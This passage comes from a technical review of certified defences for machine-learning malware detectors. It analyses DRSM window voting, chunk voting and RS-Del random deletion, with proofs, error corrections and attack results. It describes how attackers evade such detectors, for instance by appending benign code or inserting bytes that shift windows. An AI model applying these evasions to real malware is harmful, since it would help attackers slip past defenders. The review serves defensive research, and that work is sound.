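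They also show that small edits matter in practice. They ran a set of rules for YARA, a pattern-matching tool that analysts use widely, on a sample of programs. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule, which suggests that an attacker could evade most rules by editing fewer than 128 bytes.

The argument works for successive steps of one attack but not for comparisons between attacks. Huang and colleagues allowed each attack up to 200 iterations and measured how far the altered files ended up from the originals:

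| Attack | Median edit distance |
|---|---|
| Changing header fields | 17 bytes |
| Rewriting the DOS header | 58 bytes |
| Moving code to a new section | 17.2 KB |
| Overwriting unused space | 34.7 KB |
| Appending sections from benign programs | 2.10 MB |

The largest distance is more than 100,000 times the smallest, although no attack could take more than 200 steps.

The attacks with small distances were also the least dangerous in these tests. Against an unprotected MalConv, the two header attacks succeeded on at most 1% of files, though the 86% evasion rate that Kozák and colleagues cite shows that header attacks can succeed far more often. With smoothing, the success rate of appending benign sections fell from 99% to 54% on one dataset but rose from 76% to 100% on the other. The success rate of overwriting unused space fell from 96% to 44% on one dataset and rose from 58% to 85% on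 the other. The certificates do not cover changes of this size, and smoothing did not reliably help against them.

Some single steps, such as packing a program or removing its digital signature, change a great deal. Removing an import may change few bytes but requires the source code. An attacker's work also includes writing or buying a tool, testing variants against the detector and discarding those that no longer work. None of this takes a fixed amount of effort or money per byte changed.

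Huang and colleagues concede that attacks with millions of edits exist, and describe their threat model as a step towards realistic ones. But a larger radius cannot solve the problem completely. Overwriting, inserting and deleting bytes can turn any file into any other in at most as many edits as the longer file has bytes. The region of radius n around an n-byte program therefore contains every file of n bytes or fewer. A detector certified at that radius for one malicious 1 MB program would have to flag every program up to that size. A packed copy can be almost that far from its original, so a useful detector cannot rely on edit distance to cover packing in general.

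### Certifying only the malicious verdict

Malware authors want a malicious file to pass as benign. Somebody might conceivably gain from making a competitor's legitimate program look malicious, but would normally have to alter copies that the competitor distributes. A defender can therefore replace the requirement that the verdict never change with a weaker one:

if f(x) = malicious, then f(x′) = malicious for every x′ in N(x).

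Gimenez and colleagues build this into their definition of a robust detector. Pfrommer and colleagues call the general problem "asymmetric robustness certification" and the class that needs protection "sensitive".

For some regions, only this weaker requirement is achievable. Suppose a detector reads counts of imported functions, and the attacker can add any number of imports but remove none. If any benign program and any piece of malware are each given the other's imports, both end up with the same counts and must receive the same verdict. If neither verdict was allowed to change, the two original programs must also have had the same verdict. This holds for every such pair, so a detector with two-sided guarantees against unlimited additions could not separate malware from benign software. The one-sided requirement avoids the contradiction because the detector can classify both enlarged programs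 as malicious.

When the certified radius is limited, a defence can increase it for malicious verdicts by giving up protection for benign ones. Huang and colleagues' detector classifies copies of a file with most bytes deleted, and normally requires half of the copies to vote malicious. If it flags a file when only 5% do, an attacker has to eliminate far more of the malicious votes. The researchers adjusted the base classifier to hold the false positive rate at 0.5%. With the 5% threshold, the median certified radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell from 137 to 10 for benign ones. The share of missed malware changed little, from 6.8% to 6.6%. Lowering the threshold to 1% added only 4 bytes to the malicious radius, and at 0.5% the radius fell to 506.

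A one-sided goal also allows certificates that take very little computing. Pfrommer and colleagues use a network whose malice score g is convex, which means that its graph never drops below any of its tangent planes. For a change δ to the input, this gives

g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ,

where ∇g(x) is the slope of the score at x. If a positive score means malicious, the verdict cannot change while the length of δ is less than g(x) divided by the length of the slope. With a score of 2 and a slope of 0.5, for example, the radius is 4. The calculation needs no random sampling, and the result is certain. It gives no certificate for benign verdicts, because a tangent plane limits how far a convex score can fall but not how far it can rise.

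Convexity also restricts what the network can learn, because the inputs it classifies as benign must form a convex set, with no dents or separate pieces. To loosen this restriction, Pfrommer and colleagues first pass the input through a fixed feature map, then divide the radius by the largest factor by which the map can stretch distances. The radius is still a distance between numerical inputs, so for malware it does not specify which changes to a file are covered.

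A defender who gives up certificates for benign verdicts loses some information. Suppose a scanned file of unknown origin receives a benign verdict with a certified edit distance of 137. The detector would also classify every file within 137 edits of it as benign, so the scanned file cannot be a sample the detector catches that was altered by up to 137 edits. With the 5% threshold, this assurance shrinks to 10 edits for the median benign file.

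## Certifying against one altered block by voting over windows

Changes confined to one block are the easiest to certify against, because a single block can cover only a limited part of a file. If a detector judges separate parts of the file independently and then takes a vote, the block can change only the votes from the parts it overlaps. A large enough majority therefore proves that no such block can change the verdict.

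### From photographs to bytes

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced this method in 2020 and called it "(de)randomized smoothing". They designed it for photographs, where an attacker might place a printed patch in the scene. In one version, the base classifier receives only a narrow vertical band of the picture and makes one classification for each position of the band. If the picture is W pixels wide, the band s pixels and the patch m pixels, the patch appears in only m + s − 1 of the W bands. The method can classify all W bands instead of a random sample, so the vote is exact and the certificate has no probability of error.

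Saha and colleagues adapted de-randomized smoothing to programs in DRSM (De-Randomized Smoothed MalConv). DRSM pads or truncates the file to MalConv's usual input of 2 MB and cuts it into n non-overlapping windows of length w. A MalConv network with a shorter input, trained on windows given the whole file's label, classifies each window as malicious or benign. Their published training code takes the window's number as a setting, so each position gets its own network. The file receives the majority label, and a tie counts as malicious.

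An altered block of p bytes touches at most

D = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1

windows, where ⌈p/w⌉ is p/w rounded up. The extra one is there because the block may start partway through a window. Suppose a file gets m malicious votes and b benign ones. At worst, the attacker turns D malicious votes into benign ones, which leaves m − D against b + D. The verdict stays malicious if the first number is at least as large as the second, so the file holds a certificate if

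m ≥ b + 2D.

Since m + b = n, this is the same as m ≥ n/2 + D. With 8 windows of 256 KB each, a block of 255 KB touches at most two, so a certificate needs 6 of the 8 votes. With 24 windows of about 85 KB, a block of 200 KB can touch four, so a certificate needs 16 of the 24.

Even a unanimous vote cannot give a certificate if D is more than n/2. The largest altered block that DRSM can certify against is therefore half the input minus one window, which is 512 KB with 4 windows, 768 KB with 8 and about 939 KB with 24.

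Windows that don't overlap require much less computing but give a somewhat weaker certificate. With 24 windows, a 200 KB block can affect 4 of the 24 votes (17%). If windows of the same length overlapped, as the bands do in a photograph, with one starting at every byte, the block would affect only about 14% of the votes, but the detector would have to classify two million windows per file.

### More windows, lower accuracy

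Saha and colleagues trained DRSM with six different numbers of windows. They report certified accuracy for many values of D, and the table below converts these to three block sizes. For comparison, plain MalConv was 98.61% accurate.

| Windows | Window length | Accuracy | Certified, 80 KB block | Certified, 200 KB block | Certified, 400 KB block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 KB | 98.18% | 12.20% | 12.20% | 12.20% |
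| 8 | 256 KB | 97.79% | 40.85% | 40.85% | 18.85% |
| 12 | 171 KB | 95.88% | 46.21% | 32.90% | 24.21% |
| 16 | 128 KB | 93.30% | 49.17% | 31.79% | 17.01% |
| 20 | 102 KB | 91.15% | 52.68% | 47.13% | 28.47% |
| 24 | 85 KB | 90.24% | 53.97% | 45.10% | 26.80% |

Using more windows lowers accuracy because each window is shorter and less likely to contain enough evidence that the file is malicious. It raises certified accuracy for small altered blocks because losing two votes matters less among 24 than among 4.

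The paper's main comparison sets D at 2 for every model, but two windows can hold a block of up to 512 KB in the 4-window model, 256 KB in the 8-window model and only 85 KB in the 24-window model. The certified accuracies of 12.2%, 40.85% and 53.97% therefore apply to different block sizes. For a 200 KB block, the 24-window model's certified accuracy is only about four percentage points higher than the 8-window model's, and its ordinary accuracy is more than seven points lower. The paper's text also gives certified accuracy for a 200 KB block as 37% to 64%, but its table gives 12.2% to 47.13%.

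The 4-window model's certified accuracy of 12.2% is low partly because of the rule for ties. A malicious file can be certified at D = 2 if all four windows vote malicious, but a benign file never can, because it would need more than four benign votes. The test data has about as many benign files as malicious ones, so 12.2% of all files is roughly 24% of the malware. For someone who cares only about malicious verdicts, the model is about twice as good as its certified accuracy suggests, though still poor.

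The loss of ordinary accuracy is more serious than it looks in the table. Saha and colleagues give no false positive rates for these models. If the errors were evenly divided between malicious and benign files, the rate would be about 1.8% with 4 windows and 9.8% with 24, while many detection tasks require 0.1%. An earlier defence, a MalConv whose final weights cannot be negative, was even less accurate, at 88.36%.

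All these figures come from the PACE dataset, which Saha and colleagues built because copyright usually prevents researchers from sharing benign programs. For the same reason, EMBER and similar collections contain only extracted features for their benign files. PACE lists a web address and a checksum for each of about 15,500 benign programs from free download sites, half of them from SourceForge. Anyone can download and verify the programs as long as the addresses work. Saha and colleagues collected the list in August 2022, together with an equal number of malicious files from the malware archive VirusShare. They report that a second version, from September 2023, has 18,500 benign files.

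The dataset also showed how quickly benign software changes. A MalConv model trained on files from 2017 and 2020 was 98.91% accurate on test files from the 2020 collection, but it wrongly flagged 12.22% of the benign programs in PACE.

### Nine attacks

Before DRSM took its final form, Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers* that appending a single computed block of bytes to malware lowered MalConv's detection rate by 80%. The block was 2% to 8% of the size of the files, and an attacker could reuse it on new malware without further computation. When they tested a smoothed detector with windows of 10,000 bytes, the reusable block evaded it in 19.35% of cases, and blocks computed separately for each file evaded it in 59.02%.

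For the final version, Saha and colleagues ran nine attacks, each on 200 malicious files that the detector had classified correctly. In eight, the attacker knew the base networks. The ninth, GAMMA, adds sections from benign programs, and its attacker could only query the detector. The table gives the percentage of files that evaded detection.

| Attack | One altered block? | MalConv | 4 windows | 8 windows | 12 windows | 24 windows |
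|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appending 10 KB | yes | 82.5 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rewriting part of the DOS header | yes | 16.5 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rewriting nearly all of the DOS header | yes | 49.5 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Enlarging the DOS header | partly | 98.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Filling spare space in sections | partly | 79.5 | 22.5 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Changing header fields | partly | 26.5 | 10.0 | 17.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
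| Adding benign sections (GAMMA) | partly | 24.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moving instructions | no | 89.5 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Replacing instructions | no | 18.0 | 9.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The successes in the first three rows do not contradict the proof, because most files have no certificate. The DOS header is at the start of the file, so rewriting it changes only the first window and at most one vote. This evaded the 4-window and 8-window models in 41.5% of cases, so for at least that share of the malware the verdict depended on a single vote.

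Header-field changes worked better against 8 windows than against 4. Saha and colleagues suggest that the changed fields may have been spread over more windows. That is unlikely, because an ordinary program's headers take up a few kilobytes at most and the first of 8 windows holds 256 KB. Narrow majorities in the vote are a more likely reason.

Voting over windows also helped against the two attacks on instructions, which fall outside the threat model. Saha and colleagues suggest that the changes were spread over many windows and so had little influence on any one vote. The attacker who moved instructions could increase the file's size by only 1%.

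The low success rates with 16 or more windows are weak evidence of safety, because the attacks were not designed to defeat a vote. Nobody tried to alter every window, for example. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They say such an attacker would need to know the window length and find bytes to change in each window, which they consider difficult but feasible. The attacker could also append far more than 10 KB.

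### Shifted bytes

Enlarging the DOS header was the most successful attack on the smaller models. Saha and colleagues first counted this attack as fully inside their threat model because the new bytes form one block. In the published paper, they count it as only partly inside because the inserted bytes shift the rest of the file to later positions.

Saha and colleagues state that the attacker may overwrite, append or insert bytes within one block, but the formula for D, the maximum number of windows the block can affect, assumes that everything outside the block stays where it was. Inserting 512 bytes near the front of a 2 MB file moves the last 512 bytes of every window into the next one. With 8 windows, D is 2, but the insertion alters all eight. The certificate is therefore valid for overwriting a block or appending one at the end, but not for inserting one in the middle.

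MalConv reads its input in fixed blocks of 500 bytes, which makes it less likely that most votes will survive a small shift, even though most of the content in each window stays the same. After a shift of 512 bytes, every later block starts 12 bytes from the nearest old starting point and contains a different combination of bytes. Saha and colleagues report certified accuracy for malicious and benign files together, so we cannot tell from the attack results whether any of the files that evaded detection had a certificate.

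Large insertions can also push a program's sections out of the detector's input. If an attacker moves all the sections back by 2 MB, the detector reads only the headers and 2 MB of filler. The vote then depends almost entirely on bytes the attacker chose. Any detector that truncates its input has this weakness, whether or not it uses windows.

Saha and colleagues suggest cutting the file at its section boundaries and training a separate network for each section, so that an insertion in one section would not affect the others.

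### Padding and separate blocks

Many programs are much smaller than 2 MB. Gibert and colleagues use the BODMAS dataset, which contains 57,293 malicious files from 2019 and 2020. About two thirds of these files are no larger than 1 MB. A 600 KB program fills two of DRSM's eight windows and part of a third, and the other five contain only zeros.

Saha and colleagues write that the networks mostly classify padding at random, and that DRSM "does not take them into consideration". A trained network always gives the same output for the same zeros, so "random" must mean that the vote is unrelated to the file. The quoted phrase probably means that DRSM excludes windows of padding from the vote, but it could mean that DRSM gives them no special treatment. In both cases, short files are hard to certify.

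If padding has no vote, the 600 KB program has three votes. A certificate at D = 2 requires a lead of four votes, so the program cannot be certified at that level even if all three windows vote malicious. With 24 windows, the program fills eight, and a unanimous vote would certify against an altered block of up to 256 KB.

If padding does vote, five of the eight votes are the same for every 600 KB file. Certifying malware of this size takes six malicious votes, and the program itself supplies at most three, so at least three of the five padding votes must be malicious. Certifying a benign program of this size takes seven benign votes, so at least four of the five must be benign. DRSM could therefore certify malware of this size or benign programs of this size, but not both.

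In the Princeton University thesis *Extending Image-Based Techniques for Certifiably Robust Defense of Malware Classifiers*, Lee (2025) tries to correct DRSM's weakness with small files. Lee's first model, DRSM2, makes better use of the base classifiers on small inputs and had higher ordinary and certified accuracy than the original DRSM.

When an attack changes several separate blocks, of lengths p₁, p₂ and so on, the bound becomes the sum of ⌈pᵢ/w⌉ + 1 over all the blocks. Each block counts as at least two windows, however short it is. With 8 windows, two short blocks require a unanimous vote and three make a certificate impossible. With 24 windows, a certificate is possible for at most six short blocks. If an attacker fills the spare space at the end of five sections, that counts as ten windows, and a certificate needs 22 of the 24 votes. Replacing instructions can involve hundreds of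 small changes, far too many for any certificate of this kind.

The sum overstates the damage when several altered blocks fall in the same window. For example, all changes to an ordinary program's headers affect only the first window, so a defender who certified against header changes alone could count one window in total instead of two for each changed field.

### Short chunks that follow the sections

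Gibert, Zizzo and Le published a similar scheme in 2023 that certifies against overwritten and appended blocks. Gibert and colleagues extended it in 2024 to blocks inserted elsewhere in the file. Their windows, which they call chunks, are 512 to 4,096 bytes long, much shorter than DRSM's. A single network, trained on chunks cut at random positions in the training files, classifies all of them. The number of votes depends on the length of the file, so a short program does not produce many empty windows.

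To handle shifted content, the detector first pads the headers and each section with zeros until their lengths are multiples of the chunk length. Each section then starts on a new chunk. If an attacker inserts a new section before an old one, the old section moves back by a whole number of chunks, so its chunks keep the same content and get the same votes.

With chunks of 512 bytes, the usual file alignment already does most of this work. The added zeros matter more for longer chunks.

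The proof covers blocks inserted at the end of a section, between sections, in a new section or at the end of the file. It does not cover bytes inserted inside a section, for example by recompiling the program with one extra instruction. The rest of that section then shifts by a few bytes, which changes all its later chunks.

For overwritten blocks, Gibert and colleagues use the same condition as DRSM, m ≥ b + 2D. For inserted blocks, they require a lead of only D, on the grounds that new chunks add benign votes without removing malicious ones. This is slightly too lenient. Suppose a file is split into four 512-byte chunks, except that the last is an overlay of only 300 bytes. Three chunks, including the last, vote malicious and one votes benign. For an appended block of 512 bytes, D is 2, so the lead of two is enough for a certificate. But the first 212 appended bytes fill up the last chunk,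 which may now vote benign, and the other 300 form a new chunk, which may also vote benign. The vote is then two malicious to three benign, so the certified malware evades detection.

Counting the partly filled chunk once is a mistake, because the chunk reduces the defender's lead by two votes. The defender loses one and the other side gains one, so the condition should be m ≥ b + D + 1. Adding a section also requires changes to the headers, which can flip more votes, and the condition doesn't account for these changes. The correction makes almost no difference for a file with hundreds of chunks, but it matters for short files, especially when the chunks are long. For example, a 10,000-byte file split into 4,096-byte chunks has only three.

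The experiments used BODMAS files of up to 1 MB and three kinds of network: MalConv, MalConvGCT and AvastConv. MalConvGCT is a later version of MalConv with a second part that takes in the context of the whole input, and AvastConv has four convolutional layers. Block sizes are percentages of the original file size, and Gibert and colleagues obtained the certified accuracies for insertion with the lenient condition.

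| Network and chunk length | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, voting | Certified, 10% overwritten | Certified, 40% overwritten | Certified, 50% inserted | Certified, 90% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, 512 bytes | 96.96% | 96.06% | 93.49% | 62.49% | 85.57% | 43.06% |
| MalConvGCT, 1,024 bytes | 96.71% | 96.46% | 93.78% | 65.75% | 87.50% | 48.04% |
| AvastConv, 512 bytes | 98.69% | 96.24% | 94.06% | 61.55% | 85.49% | 41.96% |

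These figures are far higher than DRSM's, but the two sets of results come from different datasets and measure different things. A 200 KB block is 10% of DRSM's input, but a third of a 600 KB program and larger than a 150 KB one. Gibert and colleagues scale the block to the file, so a small program only has to withstand a small block.

Surprisingly, over 93% of the files are certified against an altered block of 10%, which requires slightly more than 60% of a file's chunks to vote correctly. Most 512-byte chunks must therefore each be enough for the network to guess the program's class, although many presumably hold library code, pictures or compressed data. The network may have learned how the malware in this collection was built or packed. Such clues could disappear when malware authors change their tools, and AvastConv's accuracy does vary with the period. With 512-byte chunks, it was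 96.24% on the newest files but only 86.89% on the validation files, which are older.

Gibert and colleagues also attacked the detectors with 500 malicious files, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly altered the inserted bytes and kept the versions with the lowest scores. The table shows the percentage of files that the MalConv detectors still caught.

| Attack | Plain MalConv | Voting, 512-byte chunks | Certified |
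|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 bytes in spare space and at the end | 85.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| 4,096 bytes between headers and first section | 35.6 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Ten sections from benign programs | 26.2 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| Enlarged gaps between sections | 22.2 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| All of these combined | 33.0 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

The second row involves the same kind of shift that defeated DRSM with 4 and 8 windows, but here it had almost no effect because 4,096 bytes is exactly eight chunks. The benefit varied between networks. Against the ten benign sections, plain MalConvGCT caught 93.8% of the files, and the voting version with 2,048-byte chunks caught 93.0%.

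Gibert and colleagues report that chunk voting also did better than random deletion, but they deleted only 3% of the bytes in each copy, whereas Huang and colleagues delete most of them.

Voting over chunks takes little computing. On an ordinary processor, it took 0.054 seconds per file with MalConv, compared with 0.013 for the plain network and about 0.28 for random smoothing with 20 copies. An analyst can also use the separate votes to see which parts of a file look malicious.

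### Outvoting the malware

Whatever the chunk length, the certified accuracy of a majority vote falls to zero when the attacker overwrites half of a file or inserts a block as large as the file itself. When Gibert and colleagues inserted blocks of benign code, detection fell sharply once the block was as large as the original program. They call this a key vulnerability, but argue that the scheme still forces attackers to insert far more than the few hundred bytes that can defeat other detectors.

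An attacker can easily add bytes to a file, though. Someone with a 300 KB piece of ransomware can append 400 KB copied from a benign program. If the network classifies the copied chunks correctly, each one counts as a benign vote, and these votes outnumber the rest. The attacker doesn't need to know how the network works or calculate anything, and the attack succeeds more reliably the better the network recognises benign code.

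Detectors can avoid this limit by not requiring a majority. Lee's second model, PCM, uses PatchCleanser, another method from image recognition. PatchCleanser masks one part of the input and classifies the rest, and repeats this with masks in enough positions that one of them must cover the altered block. It certifies the verdict if the network classifies the file correctly under every pair of masks. The network receives most of the file each time, so it does not have to recognise malware from a short window. Lee reports that PCM certifies against blocks too large for DRSM2, though DRSM2 has higher ordinary and certified accuracy.

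Masks in fixed places would have the same trouble with insertions as DRSM's windows, because an insertion shifts the bytes after it and hiding a block does not move them back. Random deletion avoids this because it does not depend on fixed positions.

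## Certifying against scattered edits by random deletion

Deleting an inserted byte moves everything after it back into place. The defender doesn't know which bytes an attacker has inserted, but a detector that randomly deletes most of a file will often delete all of them. Huang and colleagues used this idea in RS-Del, a randomized deletion method whose certificate covers insertions, deletions and substitutions anywhere in the file.

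RS-Del makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy independently with probability p. It then joins the remaining bytes, so a copy doesn't show where bytes were deleted. The base classifier labels every copy, and the smoothed classifier labels the file malicious if the malicious share of the votes reaches a threshold v, normally one half. As in Cohen and colleagues' procedure, one sample (here 1,000 copies) determines the verdict, and a second (4,000 copies) gives a lower bound m on the winning share. If m is below v, the detector abstains. The base classifier must be trained on copies with deleted bytes, because a network trained on whole files usually does badly on them.

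With p = 0.995, the deletion probability that Huang and colleagues prefer, a program of 250,000 bytes is reduced to a fragment of about 1,250 bytes, which keeps only about six pairs of bytes that were adjacent in the original.

### Why deletion is enough

Suppose an attacker inserts r bytes into a malicious file x. When RS-Del makes a copy of the altered file x′, it deletes all r inserted bytes with probability p^r. What remains is then a random copy of x, so it gets a malicious vote with probability at least m. Even if every other copy votes benign, the malicious share for x′ is at least

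m p^r.

If the attacker instead replaces r bytes, the two files produce the same copies whenever RS-Del deletes all r of those positions, which again happens with probability p^r. Malicious votes make up at least m of all the votes for x. At most 1 − p^r of them can come from copies that kept one of the original bytes, so at least m − 1 + p^r come from copies that both files share. The malicious share for x′ is therefore at least

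m − 1 + p^r.

This is lower than the bound for insertion because a substitution both adds a byte that may cause benign votes and removes one that malicious votes may have depended on.

If the attacker deletes r bytes, the copies of x that lost the same r bytes look exactly like copies of x′. These make up a share p^r of all copies of x, and those among them that are malicious make up at least m − 1 + p^r of all copies. Dividing the second share by the first shows that at least 1 − (1 − m)/p^r of the copies of x′ are malicious.

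Huang and colleagues explain that random deletion alone can also protect a detector against insertions and substitutions, because the proof only requires that similar files produce similar collections of copies. Deletion makes the copies shorter, so they take less time to classify.

For a mixture of edits, the proof uses the longest common subsequence, the longest sequence that one can obtain from both files by deletion alone. If x is ABCD and x′ is ACED, it is ACD. Every copy of x that lacks B has a counterpart among the copies of x′ that lack E, with the same letters and therefore the same vote. Both copies keep the same number of bytes, so their probabilities differ only by a factor of p for each byte by which x′ is longer than x. Write |x| for the length of x and L for the length of the common subsequence. A copy of x loses everything outside the common subsequence with probability p^(|x|−L),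 and the argument for substitutions then gives a malicious share for x′ of at least

p^(|x′|−|x|) (m − 1 + p^(|x|−L)).

In the example, the bound is m − 1 + p, so one deletion combined with one insertion does no more damage than a single substitution.

The bound is conservative because it counts every copy of x′ without a counterpart as benign. Cohen and colleagues could calculate the exact worst case for Gaussian noise, but that calculation requires the probability of each possible copy. *AdaptDel* explains that these probabilities are too hard to compute for random deletion because many different deletions can produce the same short sequence.

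### The certified radius

Of all ways to combine r edits, r substitutions give the lowest bound. *CERT-ED* (2024), which applies the same certificate to text, has the same worst case. The verdict therefore stays malicious as long as m − 1 + p^r is at least v, and the certified radius is

r = ⌊log(1 + v − m) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.995, m = 0.99 and v = 0.5, this is log 0.51 / log 0.995, or 134 bytes. If every possible copy voted malicious, m would be 1 and the radius 138, so no file can have a larger one at this setting.

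The maximum depends on p but not on the length of the file. At v = 0.5, it is about 0.69/(1 − p), so a defender who wants ten times the radius has to keep a tenth as many bytes. To certify a radius of 10,000 bytes, the amount Kolosnjaji and colleagues appended, the defender would have to delete all but one byte in 14,400. That would leave about 17 bytes of a 250,000-byte program, too few for any detector to tell much from.

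Lowering the threshold increases the certified radius without deleting more of the file. With v = 0.02, the same p and m give a radius of 699 bytes. But the detector flags any file for which 2% of the copies vote malicious, so if nothing else changes, it raises more false alarms. A benign verdict also needs 98% of the votes, and its certified radius cannot exceed 4 bytes.

Huang and colleagues avoided the extra false alarms by making the base classifier less likely to vote malicious. This also reduces the malicious votes on malware, and that loss eventually outweighs the gain from a lower threshold. The median radius for malware was close to its maximum at v = 0.05 (578 of 597 bytes) but less than half of it at v = 0.005 (506 of 1,057 bytes). By the formula, m for the median malicious file fell from about 0.995 to 0.93.

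The size of the sample also limits the radius. When all 4,000 copies are classified the same way, the lower bound m is 0.99925, and the radius at v = 0.5 is 137 instead of 138. The median radius in the main experiment was also 137, so for at least half the files no more than a handful of copies were classified differently from the rest. Huang and colleagues allow each certificate a 5% chance of being wrong, which is high for a security product. Reducing it to 0.1% would have very little effect on the radius, since a unanimous vote would still certify 137 bytes.

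MalConv reads at most 2 MB. If the detector truncates a longer file before making the copies, an inserted byte also pushes the last byte out of the input. This insertion and deletion together do no more damage than one substitution, so the radius covering all three kinds of edit remains valid.

### Radii for attackers who only insert or only delete

The certified radius is larger if the attacker can make only one kind of change. The table follows from the bounds above, with p = 0.995 and m = 0.99.

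| The attacker may | Radius before rounding down | v = 0.5 | v = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| only insert | log(v/m) / log p | 136 | 778 |
| only delete | log((1 − m)/(1 − v)) / log p | 780 | 914 |
| insert and delete | the smaller of the two above | 136 | 778 |
| substitute, with or without other edits | log(1 + v − m) / log p | 134 | 699 |

Huang and colleagues print the formulas for insertion and deletion the other way round, because they count the edits that turn the altered file back into the original. If an attacker inserts ten bytes, they count ten deletions. A defender who overlooks this would take the certified radius against appended data to be 780 bytes instead of 136.

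The larger figure is not safe. Suppose some byte value never occurs in the original file, and the base classifier votes benign whenever a copy contains it. An attacker who inserts 137 such bytes reduces the share of malicious votes to 0.99 × 0.995^137, or 49.8%, and the file is classified as benign.

For an attacker who both inserts and deletes bytes, they use the insertion formula in the table above. It is correct at v = 0.5, but at lower thresholds it overstates the number of bytes that can safely be edited whenever m is less than 1 − v. For example, with v = 0.02 and m = 0.95, it gives 770 bytes, although deletions alone are safe only up to 593. This does not affect the published experiments, which use the table's last row.

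### Accuracy at high deletion rates

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del with MalConv on two collections of Windows programs. Sleipnir2 has about 69,500 files. Its malware comes from VirusShare, and the benign half comes from a Windows 7 machine on which the researchers had installed more than 300 software packages. VTFeed has about 278,000 files that reached VirusTotal over two weeks in 2020. Files count as malicious if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged them and as benign if none did. VTFeed leaves out files flagged by 1 to 39 products, which probably makes it easier to classify than real traffic.

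The results below are for Sleipnir2, with a threshold of one half and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Abstentions | Median radius | Radius as share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (plain MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – | – |
| 90% | 97.1% | 0.2% | 6 bytes | 0.0023% |
| 95% | 97.8% | 0.0% | 13 bytes | 0.0052% |
| 97% | 97.4% | 0.1% | 22 bytes | 0.0093% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 0.1% | 68 bytes | 0.0262% |
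| 99.5% | 96.5% | 0.2% | 137 bytes | 0.0555% |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 3.4% | 688 bytes | 0.2269% |

The certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes corresponds to the 99.5% row. To certify a file at that radius, the detector must classify at least 97.4% of the file's copies correctly.

The detector does surprisingly well with one byte in 200, partly because it combines a thousand copies, which together include about 99% of the file at this rate and about 63% at 99.9% deletion. Huang and colleagues also suggest that some useful signals survive deletion, such as the file's size and how often each byte value occurs, and that others appear in many places. Almost no neighbouring bytes remain, so the network cannot recognise an instruction or a piece of text and probably relies on broad statistics such as file size and byte frequencies. An attacker can change these statistics by adding a lot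 of ordinary data.

VTFeed was much harder. With 97% of bytes deleted, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.1%, and with 99% deleted it fell to 86.9%. Half the test files are malicious and the false positive rate is only 0.5%, so nearly all the errors must be missed malware. At 99% deletion the detector misses about a quarter of the malware, in exchange for a median radius of 68 bytes, while plain MalConv misses less than 2%. Huang and colleagues report no results for VTFeed at 99.5%, the deletion rate that produced the 91% figure.

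The method takes considerable computing time. For a 1 MB file with 99% of bytes deleted, generating 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a graphics card then classified them in 0.04 seconds. Certifying the Sleipnir2 test set with 95% deletion took 65 hours, or about 17 seconds per file, compared with five minutes in total for plain MalConv. Huang and colleagues say their code is not optimised. A faster program could draw the gaps between surviving bytes at random instead of considering each deleted byte separately.

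They also compared RS-Del with randomized ablation, an earlier method by Levine and Feizi that replaces bytes with a special mask value. Because the bytes keep their positions, its certificate covers only substitutions. Even against substitutions, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius when it deleted the same share of bytes as randomized ablation masked. This may be partly because the networks trained on masked files learned more slowly and less well. Each pass through the data also took about five times as long with masked files, since masking does not shorten the input.

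### Attacks on the smoothed detector

The attack tests used 97% deletion. No file can have a certified radius above 22 bytes at that rate, so the results don't describe the detector with the 137-byte median. To save time, the attacks aimed directly at RS-Del used only 100 copies per prediction. Huang and colleagues write that the two attacks on header fields mostly stay within their certificates, but the one on the DOS header changes a median of 58 bytes. A certificate can cover that many bytes at 99.5% deletion but not at 97%.

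The table shows the percentage of files that evaded detection in the three attacks that change thousands of bytes or more. In the first two, the attacker knew the network and used its gradients, which show how each change would affect the score. Voting has no gradient, so Huang and colleagues replaced the votes with averaged scores to make these attacks possible. In the last column, the attacker prepared the files against plain MalConv and then submitted them to RS-Del.

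| Attack | Dataset | Plain MalConv | RS-Del, attacked directly | RS-Del, files prepared on plain MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving code | Sleipnir2 | 73.8 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Moving code | VTFeed | 94.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| Overwriting unused space | Sleipnir2 | 57.9 | 85.3 | 2.9 |
| Overwriting unused space | VTFeed | 96.0 | 43.9 | 1.0 |
| Adding benign sections | Sleipnir2 | 99.2 | 54.1 | 99.6 |
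| Adding benign sections | VTFeed | 76.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Deletion worked well against bytes an attacker had computed for another network, probably because such bytes work only in a particular arrangement. It did nothing against sections copied from benign programs, which look benign in any arrangement.

RS-Del appears to have cut the success of the direct attack with benign sections on Sleipnir2 almost in half, but the last column shows that files prepared against the unprotected network evaded RS-Del 99.6% of the time. The direct attack must therefore have searched poorly, and an attacker has no reason to use it when the simpler method works better. Huang and colleagues compare the effect to adding innocent words to spam until they outweigh the suspicious ones.

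### Deleting whole instructions

Attackers who alter code usually change whole instructions, and one instruction can be up to 15 bytes long. Huang and colleagues therefore also tried a version of RS-Del that deletes whole chunks instead of single bytes. They used Ghidra, a disassembler that translates machine code into readable instructions, to make each instruction one chunk. Every byte outside the code remained its own chunk. The certified radius then counted chunks instead of bytes.

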